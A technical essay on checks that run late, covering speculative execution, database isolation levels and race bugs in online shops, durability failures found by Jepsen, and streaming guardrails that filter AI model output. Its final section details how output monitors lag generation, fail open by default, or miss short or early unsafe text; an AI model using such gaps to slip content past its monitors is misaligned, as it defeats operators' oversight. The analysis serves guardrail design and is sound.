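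In the team's tests, xsyncfs was up to two orders of magnitude faster than a standard Linux file system writing synchronously. Even in tests with heavy disk use, its performance stayed within 7% of the same file system writing asynchronously. Most of the time programs spent waiting for the disk was therefore not needed to protect the user.

### A rule for late checks

Speck and xsyncfs suggest a rule for using late checks safely: a check may run late if every effect that depends on it waits. For a check c and any effect e that depends on it:

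time of release of e ≥ time when c returns "allow"

A system that holds each effect until its check passes will not release the effect if the check rejects it, crashes or never finishes. The design therefore fails closed without a separate setting, although somebody still has to decide how long to keep people waiting.

The hard part is knowing which effects depend on the check. Speculator can track them because it is part of the operating system, which handles most communication between programs. When it cannot track an effect, it makes the program wait. A system that could track fewer effects would have to make programs wait more often to be equally safe. Some AI services avoid much of this problem by holding a model's entire answer until a filter has checked it.

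The late check must also give the same result as a timely one. Speck ensures this by making its copies repeat exactly what the original did, and ZIP215 does so by setting a single definition of a valid signature. If a batch check didn't match individual verification, a system that waited for it would satisfy the rule on timing and still accept a signature it should have rejected.

Sometimes another fix adds less delay than holding output. Linux could keep deferred mode and hold every packet until the IOMMU had dropped the old permission, but this could delay a packet by up to 10 ms. Copying the packet avoids this wait and takes about a tenth of a microsecond.

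Holding output also saves little time when a program constantly needs replies from outside. If it sends a request over the network and cannot continue without the reply, both the request and the program have to wait for the check. When a program works for ten seconds and then sends one message, almost all of the checking can run during those ten seconds, but a program that exchanges a hundred messages in that time may have to wait a hundred times.

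## Databases: weaker isolation and delayed writes

Thousands of programs may check and change the same database records at once. Safety checks often rely on two database guarantees, isolation and durability. Isolation keeps programs that run at the same time from interfering with each other. Durability means that a change the database has confirmed will survive a crash. Enforcing these guarantees takes time, so many databases let users weaken them, and some weaken them by default.

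### Two withdrawals from one account

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as checking a balance and then reducing it. It ends by committing, which makes its changes official, or by aborting, which undoes them. Running transactions one at a time would be safe but slow, because whenever one was waiting for a disk or a network, the others would have to wait too, so databases overlap them. The strongest level of isolation is serializability, which means that the result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time, in some order. Under serializability, a check that works when its transaction runs alone also works when many others are running.

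Suppose an account holds $100 and two people try to withdraw $80 at the same moment. Each withdrawal reads the balance, checks that it is at least $80, and writes back the balance minus $80:

| Withdrawal A | Withdrawal B | Stored balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads $100, check passes | – | $100 |
| – | Reads $100, check passes | $100 |
| Writes $20 and commits | – | $20 |
| – | Writes $20 and commits | $20 |

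The bank pays out $160 from an account that held $100, and the record still shows $20. If the withdrawals had run one at a time, in either order, the second would have read a balance of $20 and the check would have refused it. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) calls this a lost update, because B overwrites A's change without having read it.

Read committed, a common weaker level, allows the overdraft. It guarantees only that a transaction never sees another transaction's uncommitted changes. Both withdrawals satisfy that rule, since the committed balance was $100 when each of them read it. But the balance can change after a withdrawal checks it and before that withdrawal finishes, so the result of the check can become out of date.

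Repeatable read, as Berenson and colleagues define it, prevents the overdraft with locks. Each withdrawal holds a read lock on the balance until the withdrawal ends, and neither can write while the other holds its lock. Both are stuck, so the database must abort one of them. On retry, that withdrawal reads a balance of $20 and fails the check.

Snapshot isolation avoids most of the waiting. Each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began, and the database looks for conflicts only at the end. If another transaction has meanwhile committed a change to a record that this one also changes, this one aborts. Under this rule, called first-committer-wins, withdrawal A succeeds and B has to start again.

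### Write skew

First-committer-wins compares only what transactions write, but a check can depend on records that its transaction reads and doesn't write. Berenson and colleagues describe a bank that lets one of a couple's accounts go below zero as long as the total doesn't. Suppose the two accounts hold $50 each, and each partner withdraws $80 from a different account at the same time. Both transactions read both balances, find a total of $100, and pass the check. Each then writes −$30 to a different account, so both can commit, leaving the couple $60 overdrawn.

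This problem is called write skew. Snapshot isolation allows it because the two transactions changed different records, so the database detects no conflict. Adding new records can cause the same problem. In another of the 1995 examples, a set of tasks may not exceed eight hours in total and currently takes seven. Two transactions each read the total as seven and add a one-hour task, which brings the total to nine.

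| Isolation level | Overdraft on one account | Write skew across two | New entries exceed a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read committed | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Repeatable read, with locks | Prevented | Prevented | Possible |
| Snapshot isolation | Prevented | Possible | Possible |
| Serializable | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

Real products do not always use the level names as this table defines them. According to Jepsen, a project that tests databases, PostgreSQL's "serializable" level was actually snapshot isolation before version 9.1. *When is "ACID" ACID?* (2013) reports the same of Oracle 11g. Jepsen's *MySQL 8.0.34* found that MySQL's repeatable read broke the standard's requirements for that level and seemed only somewhat stronger than read committed. A programmer who picks a level by its name may therefore get less protection than expected.

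### Validating before the commit

Optimistic concurrency control, which H. T. Kung and John Robinson proposed in 1981, can provide serializability without making transactions lock what they read. A transaction works on private copies, and the database keeps track of what it reads and what it intends to write. Just before the commit, the database validates the transaction against every other transaction that committed while it was running. Let R(T) be the set of things that transaction T read, and W(U) the set of things that another transaction U wrote. T may commit only if, for every such U:

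R(T) ∩ W(U) = ∅

This condition means that no other transaction has changed anything T read. First-committer-wins applies a looser test, W(T) ∩ W(U) = ∅. In the couple's case, each transaction wrote a different account, so the write sets do not overlap and snapshot isolation lets both commit. But each transaction also read the account that the other changed, so the stricter test aborts whichever tries to commit second. The stricter test also catches the eight-hour example only if R(T) includes searches ("all tasks in this set") as well as the records they returned.

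The database has to validate and write in one step, or another transaction could commit in between and reopen the TOCTOU gap. The bank also has to wait for the commit before paying out, since aborting the transaction does not bring the cash back. The late check is safe if both conditions are met.

A transaction that fails validation has to run again, which wastes work. Suppose that records a transaction has read are changed by others at random moments, once a second on average. The chance that a transaction lasting t seconds passes validation is then e^(−t). A transaction of 10 ms passes 99% of the time. One that takes five seconds, as an AI agent's easily could, passes less than 1% of the time and needs about 150 attempts on average. Berenson and colleagues made a similar point about snapshot isolation, which they thought was probably unsuitable for long updates that compete with many short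 ones.

### Why databases ship with weaker levels

*Highly Available Transactions*, by Bailis, Davidson and colleagues, lists the isolation settings of 18 databases as of January 2013. Only three were serializable by default, and eight did not offer serializability. PostgreSQL, Oracle and SQL Server defaulted to read committed, and MySQL to repeatable read. Read committed is still the default in many databases, according to *Your Database’s Isolation Levels Don’t Mean What You Think*, a developers' blog post from Master.dev.

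*When is "ACID" ACID?* attributes the choice of weaker isolation largely to performance. Locks limit how many transactions can run at once, and stricter isolation levels can force more transactions to abort. The post suggests that banks and airlines can still operate this way because harmful overlaps between transactions may be rare enough that the extra speed is worth the risk. Programmers may also add their own locks where needed.

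The cost is easiest to measure when a database keeps copies in several places, because the copies have to consult each other before either can safely approve a withdrawal. Bailis and colleagues measured a week of round-trip times between Amazon data centres. If each update to a record needs one round trip before the next can start, those times limit the updates to that record as follows:

| Copies in | Round trip | Most updates a second to one record |
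| --- | --- | --- |
| The same data centre | About 0.5 ms | About 2,000 |
| California and Oregon | 22.5 ms | 44 |
| California and Virginia | 84.5 ms | 12 |
| São Paulo and Singapore | 362.8 ms | About 3 |

Faster equipment can reduce the delay only so far, because light itself would need 106.7 ms for the round trip between São Paulo and Singapore, which would allow only about nine updates a second. In tests of a prototype spread over several data centres, transactions that never wait for a distant copy responded ten to a thousand times faster than traditional serializable ones.

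But Bailis and colleagues also showed that no design that always answers without waiting for other copies of the data can prevent two places from changing the same record at once. If the connection between California and Virginia fails, each side can either refuse the withdrawal or risk paying out money that the other side is paying out too. For a rule such as "never overdraw", the wait for the other copy is therefore part of the check. Many other operations don't need to wait. For example, two people can safely add photos to the same album at once if it has no limit. Bailis and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of operation and using the slow kind sparingly.

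### ACIDRain: what happened in online shops

A shop that sells a few items a second rarely gets a second request between checking a record and updating it, so a faulty check can work for years. An attacker can make this overlap more likely by sending many requests at once. In March 2014 an attacker did this to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and moved coins between accounts faster than the exchange updated the balances. Flexcoin lost all the coins it was storing and shut down.

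Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, looked for such flaws in 12 popular programs that online shops install on their own servers. The programs were written in four programming languages and together ran on about two million websites, more than half of all online shops.

They set up each program on their own machine, used it as a customer would, and recorded every instruction it sent to its database. Their tool then built a graph that represents every way in which those recorded requests could overlap, including repeats, and searched it for results that no one-at-a-time order could produce. Working from database logs meant that one tool could handle all four languages. It flagged a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations per program. Most of these did no harm, so the researchers concentrated on the data behind three rules:

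- The recorded stock must match the orders and never fall below zero.
- A customer cannot spend a gift voucher more often than its limit allows.
- The customer must pay for everything in the order.

This left a median of 37 pairs per program, for which they tried to trigger the problem on their own test shops. They confirmed 22 flaws, with nine in the handling of stock, eight in vouchers and five in the contents of the order. Only one of the 12 programs, Spree, had none. The stock flaws mostly corrupted the shop's records, but the others could let a customer spend the same voucher repeatedly or receive goods without paying.

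For eight of the 22, the researchers added a 200 ms delay between the shop program and its database, which made the gap easier to hit. They did not test live shops, and some owners may have protected theirs by changing the code or the database settings. But none of the instructions the researchers came across suggested these changes, so most shops probably ran the software as supplied.

Weak isolation caused only five of the flaws. In the other 17, the programmers had not put the check and the act into one transaction, so even a serializable database would have treated them as separate pieces of work. Raising the isolation level therefore fixes at most 23% of these flaws. On Oracle and SAP HANA it fixes one fewer, because their strongest level was snapshot isolation. Leaving the check outside the transaction is an easy mistake to make. In Magento, one of the programs, the programmers locked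 the stock record before changing it, but the program read the stock level for its check before the transaction began.

Some programs avoided particular flaws with simple code. Three read the shopping cart once and used that reading for both the price and the list of goods, so the two always matched. Spree checked a voucher's limit before marking the voucher as used, again afterwards, and once more near the end of the checkout. Requests could still overlap, but when they did, the checkouts failed.

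The developers' replies varied. Warszawski and Bailis reported 18 of the flaws (users had already reported the other four as sources of corrupted data), and developers had confirmed seven by the time of publication. A Magento user described a shop whose stock of one product had fallen to −14 during a sale. OpenCart's developer told the researchers to "use your brain!", closed two of their reports and blocked them from replying. Broadleaf's developers considered simultaneous use of vouchers a feature, because a failed checkout annoys customers. That can make commercial sense if the shop knows how much it could lose, but it was unclear whether Broadleaf had considered deliberate abuse.

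Later work suggests that such flaws persist. In 2023, Cheng, Han and colleagues examined 93 real bugs of this general kind in *Developer's Responsibility or Database's Responsibility?*. Chen, Kwon and Lee still describe these flaws as a significant security threat in *RACEDB*, and say that existing detection tools are often inadequate.

### "Saved" before it is on the disk

Isolation keeps other transactions from interfering with a check, while durability preserves the records that later checks depend on. Suppose an administrator blocks a stolen card and the system confirms the change, but a power cut then erases it. Every later check may approve the card, even if it runs on time and reads the latest data available.

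Forcing a write from memory onto the disk, an operation called a sync, takes milliseconds. Some systems therefore confirm a write first and sync it later, as with the asynchronous file writing described earlier, so a confirmed write may not be on the disk yet.

Jepsen tests whether databases meet their stated guarantees. It runs the real software on several machines, sends it random operations while causing faults, and checks the results against those guarantees. This method can find errors but cannot prove that there are none.

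NATS is a system that passes messages between programs. Its JetStream component keeps copies of each message on several servers and confirms to the sender that the message has been "successfully persisted". Kingsbury (2025), in *NATS 2.12.1*, reports that by default JetStream confirmed messages at once but synced them to disk only every two minutes. The tests gave each message a unique number and simulated power cuts by discarding whatever the servers had not yet synced. Afterwards they restarted every server and tried to read all the confirmed messages. In one run, JetStream lost 131,418 of 930,005 messages, about 14%.

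JetStream relies on copies on separate servers to protect messages held only in memory, since those servers rarely lose power together. Kingsbury explains how a single power cut can still lose a confirmed message. Suppose there are three servers, and JetStream confirms a message once two of them, A and B, hold it in memory. B then loses power and restarts without the message. If A is slow or disconnected at that point, B and C form a majority and continue without it. In a test with one simulated power cut and some paused servers, confirmed messages disappeared, and servers continued to give different answers after all of them were running again.

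Kingsbury recommended syncing every message before confirming it, or warning users prominently. Twigg (2025) replied in *Jepsen* for Synadia, the company behind NATS. Synadia kept the two-minute default and expanded the documentation. Twigg argues that one setting cannot suit everybody, and that servers in separate locations are less likely to fail together. According to NATS's current *sync_interval* documentation, users can still choose to sync on every write, which lowers maximum throughput.

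Confirming writes before syncing them to disk is a defensible default for temperature readings, which a sensor will soon replace. It is a poor default for a list of blocked cards, and an operator would have to know about the setting to change it. Several comparable systems, including MongoDB, etcd and TigerBeetle, sync writes before confirming them.

### Galera: both guarantees at once

MariaDB Galera Cluster keeps copies of a database on several servers and accepts changes on all of them. Its makers promised "no lost transactions". In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested a three-server cluster with transactions that read lists of numbers and added unique numbers to them. The order of the numbers in each list showed which transactions had read each other's changes.

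The recommended configuration for Galera turned off syncing at each commit. According to MariaDB's *--innodb-flush-log-at-trx-commit*, the database then writes its log to disk once a second and gives no guarantees after a crash. MariaDB had called this setting "a safer, recommended option" because a crashed server could recover its data from another one. But this doesn't work when all the servers crash at about the same time. In a one-minute test of such crashes, the cluster lost nine confirmed values from three records.

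Syncing at each commit made losses much rarer, but every few hours of testing, a combination of crashes and network failures still erased confirmed changes, in one case about nineteen seconds' worth across four records. This second problem looks like an ordinary bug, since it appeared with the slow, safe setting. Kingsbury's *Galera*, the bug's entry in MariaDB's public tracker, lists it as unresolved, with work planned for the last quarter of 2026. MariaDB now warns that the faster settings can lose confirmed transactions and recommends the default, which syncs each time.

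The tests also found lost updates when every server was healthy. Galera runs transactions optimistically and validates them at commit, but it checks only the records that a transaction wrote. Kingsbury warns that programs which read a value, work out a new one and write it back are probably unsafe on Galera. The withdrawal at the start of this section works this way. Every few minutes, a transaction also read data that lacked a change the cluster had already confirmed, so a check could miss a card that somebody had just blocked.

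### When two copies disagree about the order

Even when a confirmed change is safe on disk, readers can be confused if they see changes in different orders. In April 2025 Jepsen reported this problem in Amazon's RDS for PostgreSQL, a managed database service, when it runs as a cluster whose copies answer queries. AWS confirmed the behaviour and explained its cause in *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*.

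When a transaction commits, PostgreSQL records it in a log and then, in the background, removes it from a list of pending transactions. Readers on the main server don't see changes made by transactions on that list. If two transactions commit at nearly the same time, one may enter the log first but leave the list second. The main server then shows the two changes in the opposite order from its copies, which follow the log.

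Suppose one manager records an approval while another records an objection. A program reading from the main server could see only the approval, while one reading from a copy could see only the objection. No single order of events could produce both results.

AWS says the problem loses no data and also affects PostgreSQL outside Amazon. It says the problem rarely matters in practice, because operations that depend on each other usually touch the same records. PostgreSQL's developers have discussed it since at least 2013. The proposed fix numbers the commits so that every reader sees changes in log order. Until it is ready, AWS advises customers never to rely on the order of independent transactions, and to add an explicit counter or database rule where the order matters. For a safety check, the simplest solution would be to keep the approval and the objection in one record.

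Acknowledgements can be wrong about jobs as well as data. In 2026 Jepsen reported that Orkes Conductor, which runs jobs made up of many steps, could forget jobs it had accepted or mark them as complete without ever running them. Orkes fixed these errors in version 5.5.6. Jepsen's notice does not link them to any attempt to save time, but if the job that never ran was a safety check, a later step could go ahead because the check was marked as complete.

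### Group commit

A system can avoid most of the overhead of syncing without confirming writes early. With group commit, the database collects the writes that arrive while the disk is busy, saves them all to disk with one sync, and only then confirms them. Xsyncfs similarly delayed the "done" message until the data was on disk.

NATS's documentation says that syncing every message limits JetStream to a few hundred messages a second. Suppose that a disk can perform 300 syncs a second, or one every 3.3 ms, and that 10,000 messages arrive each second. If a larger batch takes no longer to sync, the designs compare as follows on a single server:

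| Design | Messages a second | Wait for confirmation | Confirmed messages at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sync each message separately | 300 | 3.3 ms, plus a growing queue | None |
| Confirm at once, sync every two minutes | 10,000 | Almost none | Up to 1.2 million |
| Group commit | 10,000 | 3.3 to 6.7 ms | None |

Each sync in the last row covers about 33 messages. A message that arrives just as a sync begins must wait for that sync and the next, which gives the upper figure of 6.7 ms. Compared with confirming messages immediately, group commit makes each sender wait a few milliseconds but removes the risk of losing over a million messages.

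This works well when many senders are active. A single program that waits for each confirmation before sending its next message is still limited to about 300 messages a second, because the database has nothing to group.

Group commit on one server also does not prevent data loss if that server's disk is destroyed, or if another server takes over before receiving the latest changes. PostgreSQL can guard against this with synchronous replication, which withholds the confirmation until a second server has the changes too. *Run Jepsen against CloudNativePG to see sync replication prevent data loss* (2025) lets readers switch this off, trigger a takeover and watch confirmed data disappear. Synchronous replication delays each confirmation by a round trip to the second server. Bailis and colleagues measured round trips of about half a millisecond within a data centre and 84.5 ms between California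 and Virginia.

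## AI guardrails that run alongside generation

Companies that run chatbots face much the same choice as the designers of a database that can confirm a write before saving it. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With streaming, the application shows each token as soon as the model produces it. At 50 tokens a second, a 160-token answer (about 120 words) takes 3.2 seconds to write, but the reader sees the first word almost at once.

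Many of these companies also use guardrails, which are filters or classifiers that inspect a model's input, output or tool calls. A guardrail on the output adds delay because it has to wait for the model to write the text and then takes time to check it. The release point is the moment when the text reaches the reader. An application can still delete a sentence from the screen after that, but the reader may already have read or copied it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks of checking streamed text.

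### Before, during or after release

An application can check text before releasing it, while releasing it, or after releasing the whole answer. Only the first can keep all harmful text from the reader. A check during release can cut an answer short, and a check afterwards can at most help the company find misuse.

A guardrail can check text before release without waiting for the whole answer. SentGuard, built by Yu and colleagues, divides the answer into chunks at punctuation marks. While the model writes one chunk, the guardrail checks all the text before it, and a buffer holds the previous chunk until the guardrail approves it. Speck applied the same principle to ordinary programs, letting them run ahead of their checks while holding back their output.

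Yu and colleagues give formulas for the total time. Let N be the number of tokens, M the number of chunks, D the time for one check and v the model's speed in tokens per second:

- Generation alone: N/v
- One check after the whole answer: N/v + D
- A pause for a check after every chunk: N/v + M × D
- Checks that overlap generation: N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(M × v)) + D

In the last formula, N/(M × v) is the time the model takes to write an average chunk. If a check takes less time than that, it finishes while the model is still generating the next chunk and adds no delay. The final D is there because the model has nothing left to generate during the last chunk's check.

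In the team's test data, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 ms. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, each chunk takes 200 ms to write, so the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | First text shown | Whole answer shown | Text shown before its verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold everything, check once | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | None |
| Pause for a check after each chunk | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | None |
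| Check during generation, hold each chunk | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | None |
| Check during generation, hold nothing | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | About 11 tokens at a time |
| Show everything, check once afterwards | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | All 160 tokens |

Holding each chunk until its check finishes, while generation continues, looks like the best choice here. It delays the first words by about a fifth of a second and the end of the answer by 36 ms. Dropping the hold saves very little time and lets the reader see a full chunk, plus another token or so, before the guardrail can intervene.

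The advantage shrinks as the model gets faster. Above about 278 tokens a second, the model writes an average chunk in less than 36 ms, so the checks start to delay it. Yu and colleagues put the added delay at 102.5 ms for a model producing 320 tokens a second, compared with 576 ms if the model pauses for every check.

These figures come from a simulation that replayed test answers using an average chunk length and check time. Real chunks vary in length, and some are very short because SentGuard also splits at commas. At 160 tokens a second, any chunk of fewer than six tokens takes less time to write than to check. The delays would probably be too small for a reader to notice, but a busy server could slow the checks by much more.

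### The vendors' modes

Several large providers let customers choose between holding text for checking and showing it immediately. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service has an asynchronous filter that returns text without buffering it. If the filter finds a violation, its signal can arrive up to about 1,000 characters (around 170 English words) after the offending text, so a reader could finish a 160-token answer before the signal arrived.

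Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, has a synchronous mode that checks each chunk of a response before releasing it and an asynchronous mode that releases chunks while the check runs. The asynchronous mode does not support masking, which replaces sensitive details such as phone numbers with a placeholder. Masking would do little good after the reader has seen the details. A company that needs masking therefore has to use the synchronous mode, which delays the response.

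OpenAI publishes a library called Guardrails that adds checks to calls to its models. The checks can run in two ways, which OpenAI's *Examples* page labels "Streaming (fast)" and "Blocking (slow)". With streaming, the application shows output while the guardrails run, whereas with blocking it validates everything first. The labels describe speed but not safety, although the short descriptions beside them make the difference reasonably clear.

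When a guardrail in the same library finds a violation, it triggers a "tripwire", which OpenAI says blocks execution by default. But if the guardrail itself fails to run, for instance because of an invalid model name, the request continues by default and the library reports that the tripwire did not trigger. A typo in the settings could therefore leave an application with no working check without its users noticing.

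OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", although in the terms used here it fails open. Developers can switch to a strict mode, which OpenAI calls "fail-secure", to raise an error when a guardrail breaks. Failing open may suit a guardrail that keeps a homework helper on topic, since a guardrail outage would otherwise stop the whole service. It is a poor default for a guardrail that detects dangerous instructions or leaked personal data.

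Guardrails can run in parallel with each other, whether or not they run in parallel with the model. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for independent checks, especially those that spend most of their time waiting for an outside service. Three checks of 100, 200 and 300 ms take 600 ms one after another but 300 ms together. This doesn't weaken the checks, provided that the application waits for all three.

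NVIDIA warns, however, that guardrails which change the input can produce wrong results when they run in parallel. Suppose one guardrail removes a customer's name while another checks whether the message is safe to send to an outside company. If the second runs before the first edits the message, its result applies to a different text from the one the application sends. This is a binding failure, and running the second guardrail after the first has finished would prevent it.

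### The case for speed

The vendors have a reasonable argument for offering the faster modes. NVIDIA notes that response time affects user experience and business results. Most requests are harmless, so holding every answer for checking delays many people to stop a few bad outputs. Checking during generation also saves computation, because the application can stop the model partway through an unsafe answer. In tests on five sets of examples, SentGuard reached its first "unsafe" verdict after reading between 5% and 27% of the answer on average, which saved between 64 and 451 tokens per answer.

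The argument is strongest when the check is slow. If each check took one second, perhaps because it called a large model run by another company, the held answer would take 16.2 seconds by Yu and colleagues' formula. Without the hold, the reader would have the whole answer after 3.2 seconds, and the last verdict would arrive 13 seconds later.

Larger chunks reduce this problem. With two chunks of 80 tokens, the same one-second check would finish while the model was writing the second chunk, and the whole answer would appear after 4.2 seconds. But the first words would take 2.6 seconds to appear, so most of the benefit of streaming would be lost. A faster guardrail is a better solution if it is accurate enough. With a check as fast as SentGuard's, releasing unchecked text would save only a fifth of a second, which is hard to justify.

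The harm from a late verdict also depends on what the guardrail is meant to catch. Stopping an insult halfway through a sentence still spares the reader the rest, though what they have already read is unpleasant. Stopping at the same point may be too late for a password, which can appear in full within half a sentence. Dangerous instructions fall in between, because the first step alone is often of little use.

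### Can the guardrail keep up?

Some guardrails judge the answer after every token instead of every chunk, which leaves much less time for each check. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small model that estimates, after each token, the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It runs each check while the main model produces the next token, so it adds delay only if the check takes longer than producing that token.

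The HaloGuard report gives the guardrail's checking time as 0.37 ms per token, but each reader's answer waits 23.7 ms for its next token to be checked. The guardrail handles 64 answers at the same time, and each 23.7 ms step checks one token from each. The 0.37 ms figure is the step time divided by 64.

At 50 tokens a second, the main model needs only 20 ms per token, so the guardrail would slowly fall behind. It would finish a 160-token answer about 0.6 seconds after the model. An application that held text until the guardrail had checked it would make the reader wait that long, while one that showed text immediately would have about 25 unchecked tokens on screen when the model finished. Longer answers would widen the gap.

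This is probably fixable. The guardrail can check several tokens in one pass, so an application could let it catch up by sending the waiting tokens together. Lenin and colleagues did not use a standard technique for reducing start-up overhead on the graphics chip, but they say it would make the step much faster for a single answer.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured faster decisions, between 2.4 and 9.5 ms. The speeds that each kind of guardrail can match, assuming that it handles one token or chunk at a time, are roughly:

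| Guardrail | Judges after | Time per check | Fastest model it can match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 64 answers at once | Each token | 23.7 ms | 42 tokens a second |
| Slowest that Kavumba and colleagues timed | Each token | 9.5 ms | 105 tokens a second |
| SentGuard | Each chunk of about 10 tokens | 36 ms | 278 tokens a second |
| Fastest that Kavumba and colleagues timed | Each token | 2.4 ms | 420 tokens a second |

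The teams used different equipment, so the table is more useful for showing the effect of checking less often than for judging which guardrail is best. SentGuard's check is the slowest, but it can keep up with a fairly fast model because it runs only once per chunk.

Kavumba and colleagues also compared the speed of their guardrails with that of the models they would protect. A guardrail decision took 24% to 97% of the time that a model with eight billion parameters needed to produce a token, and 2% to 10% of the time that a model with 70 billion needed. They conclude that the application can usually stop the answer before another token appears. But a guardrail that takes 97% of that time barely finishes before the next token, and it could become too slow if a company switched to a faster main model.

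Delay can come from waiting for a second verdict as well as from the time each verdict takes. In most of the tests, the guardrail had to give two "unsafe" verdicts in a row before the answer counted as unsafe. This avoids stopping an answer because of one odd score, but it lets at least one more token through when the application doesn't hold back any output.

### Judging an unfinished answer

Even a guardrail that is fast enough to keep up with generation has to assess text before the answer is complete. An answer that begins "To open a locked car without the key, first" might continue with advice to call a breakdown service or with a method for thieves. Stopping such answers at this point will interrupt many harmless ones, but waiting for more text may let some of the method through.

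Holding each chunk therefore guarantees that the verdict comes before release, but the verdict can still be wrong. SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences, averaged over its five test sets. If it detected an answer as unsafe only at the second sentence, the application would already have released the first. Averaging the team's first-sentence results gives a detection rate of about 80%. Some of the sentences it passed were probably harmless openings to answers that later became unsafe, but the averages do not separate these from real misses.

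Frequent checks also give the guardrail more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly objects to a safe text with probability p at each of n checks, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it stops a safe answer is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% over 16 chunks and 55% over 160 tokens. The real figures should be lower, because errors on successive versions of the same answer are far from independent. Still, this accumulation helps explain why guardrails that judge every token often need more than one high score before they intervene. SentGuard wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe answers on average, and 15.2% in the worst of the five test sets. These results count "uncertain" verdicts as "unsafe", which catches problems earlier but causes more false alarms.

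Training a guardrail on unfinished answers helps it detect unsafe content early. On one test set, a version of SentGuard trained only on complete answers detected 61% of unsafe answers within two sentences. With partial answers added to the training, it detected 89%. A guardrail designed for finished text may therefore perform well below its published accuracy when it runs on a stream.

Lenin and colleagues found another weakness that comes from training. They tested whether their guardrail was judging the answers by giving it pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. The first version classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It had largely learned to judge the request instead, so it would flag a polite refusal before the refusal had any content.

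This happened because all but 2.2% of the nearly 145,000 unsafe answers in the training data were unsafe from the first token, so the guardrail could do well in training without reading far into the answer. The team then wrote about 106,000 new answers, pairing safe and unsafe answers to the same request. About half of the unsafe ones started harmlessly. Training the guardrail further on the new answers, then averaging the old and new models, cut false alarms across six test sets from 1,465 to 912. The improved guardrail still missed 30% of the harmful answers in one test set.

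The rule for turning scores into a verdict can also cause a guardrail to miss short unsafe answers. HaloGuard stops an answer after one very high score or two fairly high ones in a row, so it can catch unsafe answers that are only a few words long. Its multilingual version needs three high scores in a row, so it cannot stop an answer of one or two tokens. Lenin and colleagues point out that such gaps hardly affect overall test results, because few of the unsafe answers in the tests are that short.

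Kavumba and colleagues instead trained their guardrail, StreamGuard, to predict from a partial answer how harmful the finished answer would be. For each partial answer in the training data, four language models each wrote four continuations, and another guardrail scored how harmful each completed answer was. StreamGuard learned to predict the average of the 16 scores. If 12 completed answers scored 1 and four scored 0, for example, its target would be 0.75, even if the partial answer contained nothing harmful yet.

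The StreamGuard team tested its guardrail on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. The largest version intervened on time in 92.6% of them, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. For a comparable guardrail that waits for text to become unsafe, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. An intervention counted as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. The team chose this definition because the exact token at which the harm began was unknown, and such sentences usually start with neutral words. If an application shows every token immediately, the reader could therefore see nearly the whole harmful sentence before an "on time" intervention. The same intervention would keep the whole sentence from the reader if the application held each sentence until the guardrail had judged it.

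Prediction makes the trade-off between early intervention and false alarms easier to adjust. When StreamGuard was trained on the worst continuation instead of the average, it intervened on time in 95.1% of cases, but its false alarm rate on a set of safe answers rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the mildest continuation reduced false alarms to 4.1%, but also reduced on-time interventions to 82.5%.

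### Exact rules for withholding text

Some guardrails look for fixed patterns of words without judging meaning. These can provide exact guarantees about what they release, but only if they handle the breaks between chunks correctly. Checking each chunk separately could miss a forbidden phrase that starts in one and ends in the next. Overlapping the chunks by a fixed amount does not fully solve this, because a pattern can allow any amount of text between its first and last words.

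The simplest correct method rescans the whole answer so far whenever a chunk arrives, and withholds the chunk that completes a forbidden pattern. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, proves that a faster method makes the same decisions for a limited class of patterns. Instead of rescanning, the faster method records how far each possible match has progressed. Each rule in Frost's system contains two patterns and blocks the answer once both have appeared.

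Frost calls the result "release-boundary equivalence". The two methods must agree every time the guardrail decides whether to release a chunk, not just on the finished answer. This applies the precedence condition to every chunk of a stream. If the faster method recognised the same pattern one chunk later, a test on complete answers would show no difference, but the forbidden text would already have reached the reader.

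Word endings are hard to match when text arrives in chunks. Suppose a pattern looks for "shape" as a complete word. It matches when a chunk ends in "shape", but if the next chunk starts with "s", the word is "shapes" and the match no longer holds. Frost's guardrail therefore treats a match at the end of the text so far as provisional. If that match completes a rule, the guardrail blocks immediately. Otherwise it waits for the next character before recording the match permanently.

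As a result, the same text can get different verdicts depending on how it is divided. If the other half of the rule is already satisfied, splitting "shapes" after the "e" would trigger a block, but keeping the word in one chunk would not. Frost says its design prevents the division into chunks from affecting the decision, which seems too strong given this example. The proof shows that the fast and slow methods agree for any given division, and both would make this extra block, though for a safety filter that at least errs on the side of caution.

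In about 202,000 tests, which covered a private set of rules and a public one, Frost found no disagreement between the methods or between versions in two programming languages. The speed advantage depended on the size of the chunks. For an answer of 16,384 characters, the median times were:

| Chunk size | Characters scanned by rescanning | Time to rescan | Time with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
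| 64 characters | 2.1 million | 96.6 ms | 30.2 ms |
| 512 characters | 270,000 | 12.4 ms | 29.4 ms |

Rescanning is wasteful with small chunks, but with large ones it was faster than the other method because it used a highly optimised search tool. Both times are for the whole answer, so either method takes much less time than running a language model as a guardrail.

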